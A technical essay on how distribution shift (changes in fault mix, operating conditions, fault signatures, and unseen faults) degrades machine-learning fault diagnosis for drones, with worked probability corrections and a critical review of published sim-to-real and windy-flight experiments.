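A fault-diagnosis model learns from its trial data how often each fault occurs and how each fault affects the readings. Either can change in service, and the two changes cause different errors. Writing the frequencies and effects as probabilities shows which errors a developer can correct with arithmetic and which need new recordings.

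Let x be the sensor readings in one window and y the fault present at the time. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of readings and fault:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(y) is the share of each fault, and p(x|y), the probability of the readings given the fault, describes the fault's signature. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each fault given the readings. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x), where p(x) is how common those readings are overall. The diagnosis therefore depends on the fault mix as well as the readings.

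### Four kinds of change

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of the data in training and in use. Four kinds of shift matter here.

In a **fault-mix shift**, the frequency of each fault, p(y), changes, but the distribution of sensor readings for each fault, p(x|y), stays the same. For instance, stricter pre-flight checks make unlocked arms rarer, but an arm that does come loose produces the same kind of readings as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this assumption as reasonable when y causes x, as a disease causes symptoms. A defect in a part likewise causes sensor readings.

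In a **condition shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a drone mostly hovered in its trials and mostly cruises in service. Readings typical of fast flight become more common, but a given set of readings still points to the same fault. A perfect model would still give the right answer for each x, but a real model was trained on few examples of fast flight and may have fitted them badly.

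In a **signature shift**, the distribution of readings for a given fault, p(x|y), changes, so the same readings point to a different fault. *DDCNN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier on a simulated quadcopter for use on a real one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same propeller fault produces different features in simulation and in flight, mainly because of noise and small errors in mounting the real parts.

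Strictly speaking, a condition shift also changes p(x|y), since more of the damaged-propeller readings now come from fast flight. The practical difference is whether a given reading still supports the same diagnosis. Wind, which *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis in windy environments* (2023) calls a significant challenge for fault classifiers, can cause either kind of shift. The model can in principle allow for wind if the readings show how windy it is. Otherwise, a motor speed that indicated a damaged blade in calm air may now be the result of a gust.

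An **unseen fault** has p(y) = 0 in the trial and p(y) > 0 in service. It often appears alongside a change in the fault mix. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) treat the two as a single problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) adds the assumption that the number of training examples of each class is fixed in advance. This fits seeded trials well, because the test plan sets those numbers, for example by scheduling twelve flights with chipped blades and none with an unlocked arm.

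One change of climate can cause all four. In an invented example, a developer tests a small winged delivery drone in a mild, dry spring and then sells it to an operator on a cold, wet coast.

| Kind of change | Effect of the move to the coast |
|---|---|
| Fault-mix shift | Ice blocks the airspeed tube far more often than anything did in the trials |
| Condition shift | Strong wind and dense air make readings common that were rare in the trials |
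| Signature shift | Testers froze the airspeed value in software, but with real ice the error varies with height |
| Unseen fault | Ice builds up on the propeller, which nobody tested |

The remedy depends on which kind of change has occurred. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses an autonomous aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. A degraded camera makes the images grainier but does not change the aircraft's usual deviations from the centreline, and the remedy is to replace the camera. A new airport changes both the images and the deviations, and the remedy is to collect more data and retrain.

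### The delivery drone in numbers

Suppose the delivery drone's model can identify three faults. The figures below are invented and cover only cases where one of the three is present.

| Fault | Recall | Share of faults in the trial | Share of faults in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 98% | 70% | 20% |
| Motor fault | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| Blocked airspeed tube | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| **All faults named correctly** | | **94.1%** | **76.6%** |

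The bottom row is the average recall, weighted by how common each fault is. In the trial it is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.941. In service it is 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.766. The share of wrong diagnoses rises from about 6 per cent to 23 per cent, although the model and the fault signatures are the same.

The calculation uses the same recall figures for both places. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that this is correct when only the mix of faults changes. A fixed model's output depends on the fault only through the readings. If each fault still produces the same spread of readings, it also produces the same spread of outputs, so its recall doesn't change.

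The model already had this weakness during the trial, but the mix of faults there meant it had little effect on the overall score. A model that never recognised a blocked tube would still have scored 91.1 per cent in the trial, but would score 46.6 per cent in service. A team that chooses between candidate models by their overall trial score therefore has little reason to prefer one that recognises blocked tubes well.

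A diagnosis can become much less reliable even if the model's recall does not change. Suppose the model mistakes 30 per cent of blocked tubes and 8 per cent of motor faults for propeller damage. A diagnosis of propeller damage is right 95 per cent of the time in the trial, where most faults are damaged propellers, but only 53 per cent of the time in service. A maintenance team that learned to trust this diagnosis during the trials would replace many undamaged propellers and leave blocked tubes in place.

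The model cannot correctly name a kind of fault that the trial never included, so such faults lower the score further. If they make up a tenth of service faults, and the other nine-tenths keep the service proportions in the table, the score falls to 0.9 × 76.6 = 68.9 per cent. All these losses are calculated rather than measured on real aircraft.

### One ambiguous reading

The same effect appears in a single diagnosis. Suppose the drone loses speed and its motor works harder than usual. A damaged propeller could explain this, and so could a blocked pitot tube if the autopilot is reacting to a false airspeed. Say these readings have a likelihood of 0.2 under propeller damage, 0.6 under a blocked tube and 0 under a motor fault. The likelihoods then favour a blocked tube over propeller damage by three to one.

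The probability of each fault is its share multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products. With the trial mix, the products are 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 for propeller damage and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the blocked tube, so the probability of propeller damage is 0.14/0.17, or 82 per cent. With the service mix, the products are 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the probability of the blocked tube is 0.30/0.34, or 88 per cent.

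Both answers are correct for the place they come from. Blocked tubes were rare in the trials, so the model learned to assume propeller damage when readings were ambiguous. That rule was sensible for the trials but is wrong on the coast, and training the same model for longer on the same trial data would only reinforce it.

### Correcting for a new fault mix

If only the mix has changed, a developer can correct the model's outputs without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the derivation. Write t for the trial and s for service. Bayes' rule holds in both:

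p_t(x|y) = p_t(y|x) p_t(x) / p_t(y)

p_s(x|y) = p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y)

In a pure fault-mix shift the left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Rearranging gives:

p_s(y|x) = [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × [p_s(y) / p_t(y)] × p_t(y|x)

The factor p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the same for every fault, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The developer therefore doesn't need to know it, and can simply multiply each probability from the model by the ratio of that fault's service share to its trial share, then rescale.

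For the ambiguous reading, the model outputs 0.824 for propeller damage and 0.176 for a blocked tube. The corresponding ratios are 0.20/0.70 = 0.286 and 0.50/0.05 = 10. Multiplying each output by its ratio gives 0.235 and 1.765. Dividing these by their sum, 2.0, gives 12 per cent for propeller damage and 88 per cent for a blocked tube, which matches the direct calculation.

Across many flights, the correction changes the diagnosis in borderline cases from propeller damage to a blocked tube. This raises recall for blocked tubes and somewhat lowers recall for propeller damage, which is a good trade-off when half of all faults are blocked tubes.

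The rule also applies to the share of healthy flight, which usually differs more between trial and service than anything else. Most of Huang and colleagues' flights had a damaged propeller, which is not true of any operator's fleet. Suppose half the trial windows contain a fault, and the model assigns a reading a 90 per cent probability of a fault. If only 1 per cent of service windows contain a fault, the corrected products are 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 for a fault and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198 for healthy flight. The probability of a fault drops to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8 per cent. Without the correction, the drone might abandon a delivery over a reading that usually comes from healthy flight.

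All this requires the service shares, which an operator may not know before release. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled service data with expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from the trial shares, EM corrects the model's probabilities for every new reading, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its new estimate of the shares. It repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing. In one test on artificial data, they trained a small network on two equally common classes, then reduced one class to 10 per cent of the test data. EM estimated that class's share at 14.7 per cent, and accuracy rose from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. With the true shares, accuracy would have been 94.0 per cent.

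*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that EM converges on the true shares only if the classifier is fully calibrated, so that, for example, predictions given a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. The classifier also has to be reasonably accurate.

Lipton and colleagues use a method that tolerates poor calibration because it needs only counts of the model's diagnoses in service and its error rates from the trial. Suppose the remaining errors on the delivery drone are small: the model mistakes 10 per cent of blocked tubes for motor faults, 2 per cent of motor faults for blocked tubes, and 1 per cent of damaged propellers for each of the other two faults. In service, the model's log would then contain 37 per cent propeller damage, 32 per cent motor faults and 31 per cent blocked tubes. An operator who relied on the log alone would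 put blocked tubes at 31 per cent of faults, when their true share is 50 per cent. Each figure in the log is a known mixture of the true shares, so the operator can solve three equations to recover them: 20 per cent propeller damage, 30 per cent motor faults and 50 per cent blocked tubes. If the model cannot tell two faults apart at all, the equations have no unique solution.

### Where the correction fails

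The derivation assumed that p_t(x|y) equals p_s(x|y), so it fails when fault signatures shift. Suppose that real ice, unlike the testers' version, rarely produces the ambiguous reading, so that the reading's likelihood under a blocked tube is 0.03 in service rather than the 0.6 estimated from the trial. Multiplying each fault's service prior by its true likelihood gives 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 for propeller damage and 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015 for the tube, which makes propeller damage 73 per cent probable. The correction still gives 88 per cent for the tube because it uses the trial likelihood. It therefore changes a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, since the uncorrected model gave 82 per cent for propeller damage.

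The signature of a fault class can shift even when the physics of each defect stays the same. The label "blocked airspeed tube" covers ice over the inlet alone and ice over both the inlet and the drain hole, which affect the reading differently. If nine in ten blockages in the trial were of the inlet alone but half are in service, the mix of readings under that label changes, even though each kind of blockage looks the same as before. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that corrections for a new mix of classes may fail when the class signatures also change, and it treats each class as several hidden subclasses whose shares can change. A simpler option for developers is to label the two blockages separately when the trial records allow it.

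The correction also fails when a fault's trial share is zero, because the ratio would then require dividing by zero. If the trial had included no blocked tubes, propeller damage would be the only explanation left for the ambiguous reading, since a motor fault cannot produce it. Even an ideal classifier would then give propeller damage 100 per cent and the blocked tube zero, which the correction could not increase.

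Lipton and colleagues require the training data to contain every class that occurs in service. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) illustrates the problem in text classification, where some systems shorten the list of labels before choosing one. If the shortlist omits the right label, that label gets probability zero, and no correction for prevalence can raise it. In a simulation, the estimated share of each label became steadily less accurate as the shortlist omitted the right label more often.

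### Faults that are not on the list

The classifier of Zhang and colleagues has five outputs: all propellers healthy, or damage to one of the four. Its last step is a softmax, which turns a score z for each option into a probability:

probability of option j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_5)]

The five probabilities always add up to 1, so when a motor mount cracks, the model has to divide the total among five options, none of which is right. Liu and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained on cats and dogs, which has to label a monkey as one or the other.

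The model can also give the wrong fault a high probability, because a softmax measures only how far one score is ahead of the rest. Suppose the cracked mount produces a score of 4 for propeller 3, 1 for propeller 1 and 0 for the other three options. The softmax then gives propeller 3 a probability of 91 per cent. If the crack widens and all the scores double, that probability rises to 99.7 per cent, even though the aircraft is now less like anything in the training data.

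*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this overconfidence is a general property of ReLU networks, a very common kind. These networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The units divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying almost any reading by larger and larger numbers eventually keeps it within one region, where the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit and the leading probability approaches 100 per cent. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers will not catch such readings.

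The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited size. A real accelerometer has a maximum reading, so the proof doesn't guarantee near-certainty for any fault on a real drone. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers at least a partial remedy. It adds an extra class and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

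However, many unseen faults will be close to the training data, where the extra class offers no such guarantee. Ice on one propeller, for example, makes its motor turn faster, much as a chipped blade does. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that classifiers in general often give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown cases that resemble known classes. If the model labels ice on propeller 3 as "damaged propeller 3", the wrong answer might even be useful, because the right response to either fault may be to land. The same label would be harmful for a loose wire in motor 3's speed sensor, since the controller might then take load off a healthy rotor.

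A model can also label a new fault as "healthy". Training rewards a network only for using signals that separate the conditions in its training data. If the trials covered only propeller and motor faults, motor speed and vibration may have been enough to tell them apart, and the network may have learned to ignore airspeed. If a pitot tube then freezes in cruise, motor speed and vibration may at first stay normal. Because the faulty airspeed reading has no influence on the output, the model reports a healthy aircraft, possibly with high confidence.

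Overall accuracy on known faults does not show any of this. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), which concerns industrial plants, therefore counts two kinds of error separately: unknown faults that the model classifies as a known state, and known states that it classifies as an unknown fault. It notes that the first kind can lead to incorrect decisions, while the second adds to the operators' workload. The difference in consequences is even greater for a drone in flight, because there may be no operator watching to question the decision.

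In service, unseen faults and new conditions are likely to occur together. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) addresses this problem for machinery bearings, where a model trained at one set of shaft speeds must handle different speeds and new faults. The combination is harder because a known fault at a new speed and a new fault both look unfamiliar. A model will therefore misjudge known faults at new speeds if it treats everything unfamiliar as a new fault, and will miss new faults if it tolerates unfamiliar readings.

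### Learning the day instead of the fault

A classifier can score well in a trial without having learned the fault signatures. Suppose a team tests a multirotor with damaged propellers on Monday and weak motors on Tuesday, and Tuesday is ten degrees colder. The colder air is denser, so every rotor turns just under 2 per cent slower. By comparison, a propeller that has lost 5 per cent of its lift makes its rotor turn 2.6 per cent faster. The weather therefore changes rotor speed nearly as much as the fault does, and the change appears on all the rotors in every data window from Tuesday.

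A network that learns "slow rotors mean a weak motor" will then be right throughout the trial. Its rule relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Liu and colleagues describe the best-known example, a set of photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear against water. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognise the water and then misclassify a waterbird on land. Similarly, the drone's network would wrongly diagnose a weak motor several times in a row on the first cold morning in service.

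The model can identify the day from battery condition, a slightly different payload position or the route, even without temperature or date data. Randomly dividing windows into training and test sets does not expose this shortcut, because both sets contain windows from the same days.

Many trials are laid out in a way that lets a model learn shortcuts. When testers fit a cut blade before take-off, every window of that flight has the same label, so anything peculiar to that flight is associated with the fault. In the real flights that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, each of the five conditions had its own flight of about two minutes along its own path, and the four broken propellers were damaged to different degrees. A classifier trained on those flights could have learned to recognise the paths instead of the faults. Their classifier could not have learned this shortcut, because all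 its faulty training examples came from a simulator in which every condition followed the same waypoints.

When a fault starts in mid-air, one flight supplies both healthy and faulty windows, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *ALFA* the faulty stretch always comes at the end of the recording, when the battery is most drained, so a model that receives battery voltage could learn to associate a low battery with a fault. None of these datasets' creators reports that a model did so, and it would be hard to tell from a high score alone.

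The best defence is to fly each fault on several days and several faults on each day, with healthy flights in between. Cold air then occurs with every label, so it no longer predicts any of them. This schedule takes some extra mechanical work but need not add flights.

### Detectors trained on healthy flight

A detector trained only on data from healthy flight avoids several of these problems. It has no list of faults, so it cannot mislabel an unseen fault as a known one, and the mix of faults in the trial cannot bias its training. In the notation above, it models only p(x|healthy) and raises an alarm when a reading is improbable under that distribution.

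de Silva, Callaham and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data*, built such a detector for sensors. A simple linear model learns typical behaviour and predicts a sensor's next value, partly from other sensors. The detector squares the gap between prediction and measurement and averages it over recent readings, so that brief noise has little effect. They tried it on commercial flight-test data, presumably from a crewed aircraft, in which one of two duplicate sensors broke just before 2,500 seconds. The average gap stayed negligible until then and grew after the break. The method still needed labelled failures to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm.

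The drawback of such a detector is false alarms in new weather. Suppose its error on healthy windows follows a normal distribution, and the developer sets the alarm limit three standard deviations above the average. About one healthy window in 740 will exceed the limit. If winter raises the average error by two standard deviations, the limit is only one standard deviation above the new average, and about one in six will exceed it.

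This can make the alarm useless to an operator. Suppose there are 1,000 flights a month, with one check on each, and five of the aircraft have a fault that the detector always catches. In trial weather there would be one or two false alarms, so most alarms would be genuine. In winter there would be about 158 false alarms, and only 3 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Crews would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the limit would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss smaller faults.

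New weather can also hide a fault. A healthy multirotor that hovers at 5,000 revolutions a minute at 15 °C needs only about 4,780 at −10 °C. At the lower temperature, a propeller that has lost a tenth of its lift turns at about 5,040, within 1 per cent of the speed the detector learned as normal. A detector that checks each rotor against its usual speed would miss the damaged one and might raise an alarm about the other three.

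## What experiments show about diagnosis in new conditions

To measure how much worse a diagnosis model performs in a new setting, researchers need fault data from at least two settings. Some teams simulate the training faults and record only the test faults in real flights. A team at the National University of Singapore did this three times in 2023, each time to diagnose a broken propeller on a quadcopter. The first two tests took place indoors and the third outdoors in wind, so they show how one approach performed as conditions became harder.

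### From simulation to indoor flight

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis with Deep Learning*, chose the inputs for their network from the equations of motion. A quadcopter rolls when the rotors on its two sides produce different amounts of lift. Leaving out a small term for rotation already under way, the relation for a healthy drone is:

I a = L c (Ω₃² − Ω₄²)

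Here a is the roll acceleration, I is the drone's moment of inertia (its resistance to rolling), L is the distance from the centre to each rotor, and c is the lift coefficient. If propeller 3's lift coefficient falls by a tenth, Ω₃² has to be about 11 per cent higher than Ω₄² to keep the drone level. The right-hand side is then well above zero although the drone isn't accelerating, and the network can learn to recognise the fault from this mismatch. The network's inputs were the angular accelerations and the squared speeds of all four rotors. The drone could not measure its rotor speeds, so the team used the commanded speeds and assumed that the motors followed them exactly.

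The network was trained on 800 simulated samples of each of five conditions: healthy, or one of the four propellers broken. It was tested on 800 real samples of each, from indoor flights of about two minutes. Accuracy averaged 73 per cent with more conventional inputs, such as tilt angles and rotation rates, and was about 80 per cent with the new inputs. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

Domain adaptation then raised the figure to 96 per cent. This step penalised the network during training when its internal features differed between real and simulated healthy flight. It needs no data from real faults, but it assumes that simulation differs from reality in a similar way for every condition, so that matching the features for healthy flight also matches them for flight with broken propellers. The only real dataset the paper lists is the test set, so the real healthy samples used for adaptation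 were probably also test samples, which would inflate the score for healthy flight.

The team also measured how much the real drone's four motor speeds differed in steady flight and added these differences to the simulated data. Another drone, even of the same model, might need its own measurements.

In the second test, described in *DDCNN*, Zhang and colleagues changed the network so that it subtracts the average features of healthy flight from those of the sample under test, then classifies the difference. The subtraction should remove much of any constant imbalance that the real drone has and the simulator lacks. This time the healthy data came from a separate indoor flight of about five minutes. They trained each network ten times from different random starting weights.

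| Network, trained on simulated faults | Average accuracy in real indoor flight | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 52.9% | 9.0 points |
| Residual shrinkage network, from earlier drone research | 59.4% | 0.9 points |
| Difference network | 85.5% | 4.5 points |
| Difference network with domain adaptation | 99.1% | 0.5 points |

Other researchers had already found the network design in the second row accurate on real drone data, but their training and test samples came from the same flights. When the training faults came from a simulator, the network misdiagnosed two in five samples.

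The plain network scored 52.9 per cent here, although a similar network with the same kinds of input had reached about 80 per cent in the first study. The adjusted simulator may explain the difference, but the test flights also changed, so it is hard to be sure. The ten runs had a spread of nine points even though they used the same data, so a team that trained the network only once could easily have reported 45 or 60 per cent.

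High scores in simulation can hide poor performance in real flight. Sarker and colleagues cite an earlier classifier by the Singapore team that scored above 99 per cent in simulation but 76.3 per cent in real indoor flights. De Alvear Cárdenas and de Visser report 98.86 per cent for a design that combines a camera with motion sensors to distinguish 17 conditions of a Parrot Bebop 2. They trained and tested it on simulated flights. Given the drop of more than 20 points in the Singapore case, their figure is a poor guide to how well the design would work on a real Bebop.

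The 99.1 per cent result is good evidence that a few minutes of healthy flight can correct much of the signature shift between a simulator and one real drone. But the healthy flight and the test flights took place in similar indoor conditions, where the air is much calmer than over a street, and the pilot flew the healthy one in an area of only 30 square metres.

### From indoors to wind

*Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis in windy environments* describes the outdoor test. The simulated training data covered still air and winds of 5 and 10 metres a second, with 1,500 samples of each of the five conditions. The team then flew the healthy drone outdoors once to collect 1,500 more samples for adaptation. The test flights supplied 5,650 samples in wind that averaged about 3 metres a second, with gusts of about 6. These speeds were within the simulated range, so the new condition for the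 model was a broken propeller in real wind.

The team averaged the probabilities from an ensemble of ten networks. Outdoors, the ensemble identified the condition correctly in 58.3 per cent of samples, whereas a single network of the same type had reached 99.1 per cent indoors. The smallest ensemble with published outdoor results had three networks and scored 59.8 per cent, and larger ensembles of up to 100 networks scored between 57.0 and 60.2 per cent. Adding networks hardly helped, presumably because they had all learned from the same simulated wind and made similar mistakes.

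The ensemble diagnosed a broken propeller in about a third of the healthy samples and labelled many damaged propellers healthy. Average recall for the four faults was about 56 per cent, calculated from the overall score and the result for healthy flight. Recall probably varied between the broken propellers because they were not equally damaged, and the ensemble was confident more often about propellers 2 and 3, which had the most damage.

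The roll equation suggests one reason for the fall. To stay level in uneven wind, the drone needs unequal rotor speeds with zero roll acceleration, the same mismatch that a broken propeller causes. Subtracting the average of one healthy flight removes a constant offset but not one that changes whenever the drone turns or a gust arrives.

It is unclear how much of the 40-point fall is due to wind. The outdoor networks were trained on half as many simulated samples per condition as the indoor ones, and the drone followed programmed waypoints outdoors, whereas a pilot flew the indoor tests by hand. On the flight with propeller 4 broken, the drone did not go to its waypoints, for reasons the team could not establish, and a pilot took over. Calm outdoor flights with each broken propeller would have helped separate these effects, but the test set has none.

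### What the 100 per cent score covers

The same paper reports an accuracy of 100 per cent, which the team achieved by letting the ensemble decline to answer. This is rejection, and it depends on a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities of the five conditions. Entropy is zero when one condition has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1.61 with natural logarithms, when all five are equally likely. If one condition has 80 per cent, the entropy is 0.50 when a single other condition has the remaining 20 per cent, and 0.78 when the other four have 5 per cent each. Entropy also rises when networks in the ensemble give different diagnoses. If five networks assign all the probability to propeller 1 and five assign it all to propeller 2, the average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69.

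The ensemble gives a diagnosis only if the entropy is below a set limit. Lowering the limit leaves fewer diagnoses, and more of them are correct:

| Entropy limit | Accuracy of accepted diagnoses, ten networks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% |
| 0.8 | 87.9% |
| 0.7 | 92.6% |
| 0.6 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

At a limit of 0.7, the ensemble no longer labelled any damaged propeller healthy. At 0.5, all its remaining diagnoses were correct. It accepted 33.6 per cent of samples on average across the four faults and rejected every healthy sample.

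The rule for choosing the limit uses only samples from the healthy flight made before the test, and selects the highest limit that gives the best accuracy on them. The team had no real faulty flights to use, because the method is meant to avoid flying with broken propellers before release. Healthy flight also reveals false alarms that call back a working drone, the error the team particularly wanted to prevent.

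But this rule counts accuracy as 100 per cent if the ensemble rejects every healthy sample, because no answer was wrong, so a limit can qualify even if the ensemble never recognises a healthy drone. Healthy samples also cannot be used to measure how often the ensemble would confidently name the wrong propeller, such as propeller 2 when propeller 3 is broken. The ensemble made no such mistake among the accepted test samples, which is encouraging, but the method of choosing the limit did not guarantee this.

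A drone that receives no diagnosis carries on, so according to the team, rejecting every healthy sample did no harm. That is reasonable for a system that only raises alarms, but a damaged drone also carries on when the ensemble rejects a sample. Since every accepted diagnosis was correct, the 33.6 per cent is also the average recall for the four faults. The limit removed the false alarms that had affected a third of healthy samples, but it lowered this recall from about 56 per cent.

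The 33.6 per cent figure excludes healthy samples. The ensemble accepted only about a quarter of all the test data. The figure also doesn't show how long a damaged drone would fly before its first diagnosis. Each sample covers eight seconds, so an alarm might come soon after take-off if the accepted samples are spread evenly through the flight, but the drone might fly for a minute or more without an alarm if they all fall in one calm stretch.

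The team chose ten networks after seeing the test results, and it compared ensembles of different sizes at the limit where each first reached 100 per cent on the test flights. With 20 networks, the acceptance rate rose to 37.8 per cent, at a limit of 0.6. Settings chosen on test data tend to perform less well on new flights. Stronger wind could also cause confident errors that did not occur in the healthy calibration flight.

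The paper contrasts this with industrial machinery, where researchers have proposed sending uncertain cases to a human expert. A factory may be able to check a doubtful bearing, but the Singapore team points out that after a large change in conditions the expert would receive many samples, and an autonomous drone may have nobody available to check them.

### New sensor faults and new airflow

The 2020 study by de Silva and colleagues tested changes in the kind of fault separately from changes in conditions, which flight trials usually mix together. Its detector uses a decision tree, a series of learned yes-or-no rules, to decide how large a gap between the predicted and actual readings should trigger an alarm.

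The first simulation modelled the lift on a wing that pitches up and down until the airflow separates from it. The team corrupted the lift sensor in four ways: a catastrophic failure that scales the reading, a slow oscillation, added noise and a slow drift. They trained the tree on one kind of fault and tested it on the other three. They repeated the experiment in a second simulation, using the airspeed sensor of a business jet in turbulence.

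| Fault used for training | Recall on the other faults, pitching wing | Recall on the other faults, jet in turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure | 94.8% | 0% |
| Slow oscillation | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Added noise | 94.7% | 80.2% |
| Slow drift | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| All four (tested on the same four) | 96.4% | 97.7% |

On the pitching wing, the detector worked well on faults it had never seen, because each of them widened the gap between predicted and measured values. But if the amplitude or frequency of the pitching changed after training, the predictions became too inaccurate to be useful and detection became considerably worse. De Silva and colleagues give no figures for this.

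For the jet, success with unseen faults depended on which faults the training included. A catastrophic failure produces a large gap, so the tree trained on that fault learned to flag only large gaps. It detected catastrophic failures perfectly and missed all the other faults. Its overall accuracy was still 50 per cent, because half the test samples came from a working sensor and the tree classified nearly everything as healthy. Training on slow oscillation gave the highest recall but more false alarms.

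De Silva and colleagues conclude that if developers cannot train a detector on every fault, they should train it on those that are hardest to detect. This advice is useful for drone trials, which often start with damage large enough to see clearly. A detector whose threshold was set using only blades with 20 per cent missing could miss a small chip.

### Sensor failures in real test flights

The study also includes naturally occurring failures of a sensor that often broke. The data come from 21 commercial test flights, apparently of a crewed aircraft. De Silva and colleagues trained their detector on six whole flights and tested it on the other 15, ten of which contained a failure.

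The detector found nine of the ten failures, all within 12 seconds and five within five seconds. Most false alarms lasted about two seconds. The researchers estimated the time of each failure by eye, so the delays are approximate, but the result is good for a fairly simple model.

The detector missed the failure in flight 16 because the tree relied partly on another signal, which indicates when the instruments should collect data from the sensor. That signal is almost always either on or off, and it was off throughout the flight. The same sensor had failed as before, and the detector had found similar failures in nine other flights, but a change in how the crew or engineers used the equipment was enough to hide this one. The detector's accuracy for flight 16 was still 96.1 per cent because the sensor had worked for most of the flight.

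On Flight 19, by contrast, the detector raised false alarms for nearly 60,000 readings, about 50 minutes at 20 readings a second. De Silva and colleagues suspect that a second sensor, whose readings the model used for comparison, had temporarily malfunctioned. If so, the anomaly was real, but the detector attributed it to the wrong sensor. After the second sensor recovered, the detector identified the first sensor's failure within eight seconds.

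The faults occurred naturally in flights the model had not seen, so this is stronger evidence than a test on simulated damage. But the change between training and test was modest. All the flights came from the same test data, and the detector monitored only one sensor, which engineers already knew to be unreliable.

### The propeller studies of 2026

Two propeller studies from 2026 report high accuracy in real outdoor flight, but their test data contain few new conditions, so they are weak evidence that newer methods have solved the problem of wind.

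Huang and colleagues flew all their figure-eights at 2 metres a second and a height of 9 metres, with one flight for each combination of motor and cut. For their main model, they took 36 consecutive four-second segments from each flight, chose 20 at random for training and tested on the other 16. About four in five test segments therefore adjoin a training segment. Both sets include the same path, speed and levels of damage. The wind varied naturally over the week, but each test segment was recorded in the same wind as training segments from seconds earlier.

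Within those limits, the main model detected nearly all the damage, including cuts of 2 millimetres, and usually identified the right motor. This is impressive because the vibration spectra for cuts of 2 and 4 millimetres did not clearly differ from those of a healthy drone. But the effect of these cuts is so faint that a change in wind or speed could plausibly alter the vibration as much, and only a test on other flights would show whether the model can distinguish the two.

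Huang and colleagues describe the performance as consistent across flights, but they flew each combination only once, so they could not check this against a second flight with the same damage. The healthy drone is a partial exception because it flew three times, once in the series for each motor. An earlier version of the model, fitted to a single four-second segment, sometimes raised false alarms in healthy flight when the researchers applied it to data from all three series. The main model raised fewer, which suggests that using more segments helped.

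Estimates of the amount of damage were less stable. For a 10-millimetre cut on motor 1, one method estimated 9.95 millimetres on average from the forward accelerometer. A second method, which starts by treating every size from 0 to 10 millimetres as equally likely, estimated 5.18 millimetres from the same sensor. Huang and colleagues brought the second method's estimate close to 10 by restricting it to a range near the previously known or estimated damage. This restriction suits gradual wear but not sudden damage. For a drone with at most slight damage, the range might be 0 to 4 millimetres, and if a branch then removed 10 millimetres, the method could not estimate more than 4.

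Sarker and colleagues split the data from their calm-wind tests at random, so the training and test sets both included hover, short missions and all four cut sizes. Before the flights, they tried the design on 200 simulated scenarios, each of which supplied 2,901 overlapping samples. Neighbouring samples share 99 of their 100 rows, so the total of 580,200 greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence.

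They acknowledge that the training data partly covered the faults used for testing. Their accuracy of more than 99 per cent per rotor therefore measures how well the network interpolates within one calm trial. The Singapore result of 58.3 per cent comes from a harder test, with no real faults in the training data and real wind in the final stage, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

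### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments give fairly strong evidence about how models perform on randomly divided data, but weaker evidence about how they perform in service. Models score above 95 per cent when the test samples come from the same flights or simulator as the training samples. When conditions change, scores can fall by 20 to 40 percentage points, and averaging more networks recovers little of the loss. Data from a short fault-free flight in the new location can help a great deal, as it did indoors, but it did not prevent scores from falling in windy conditions.

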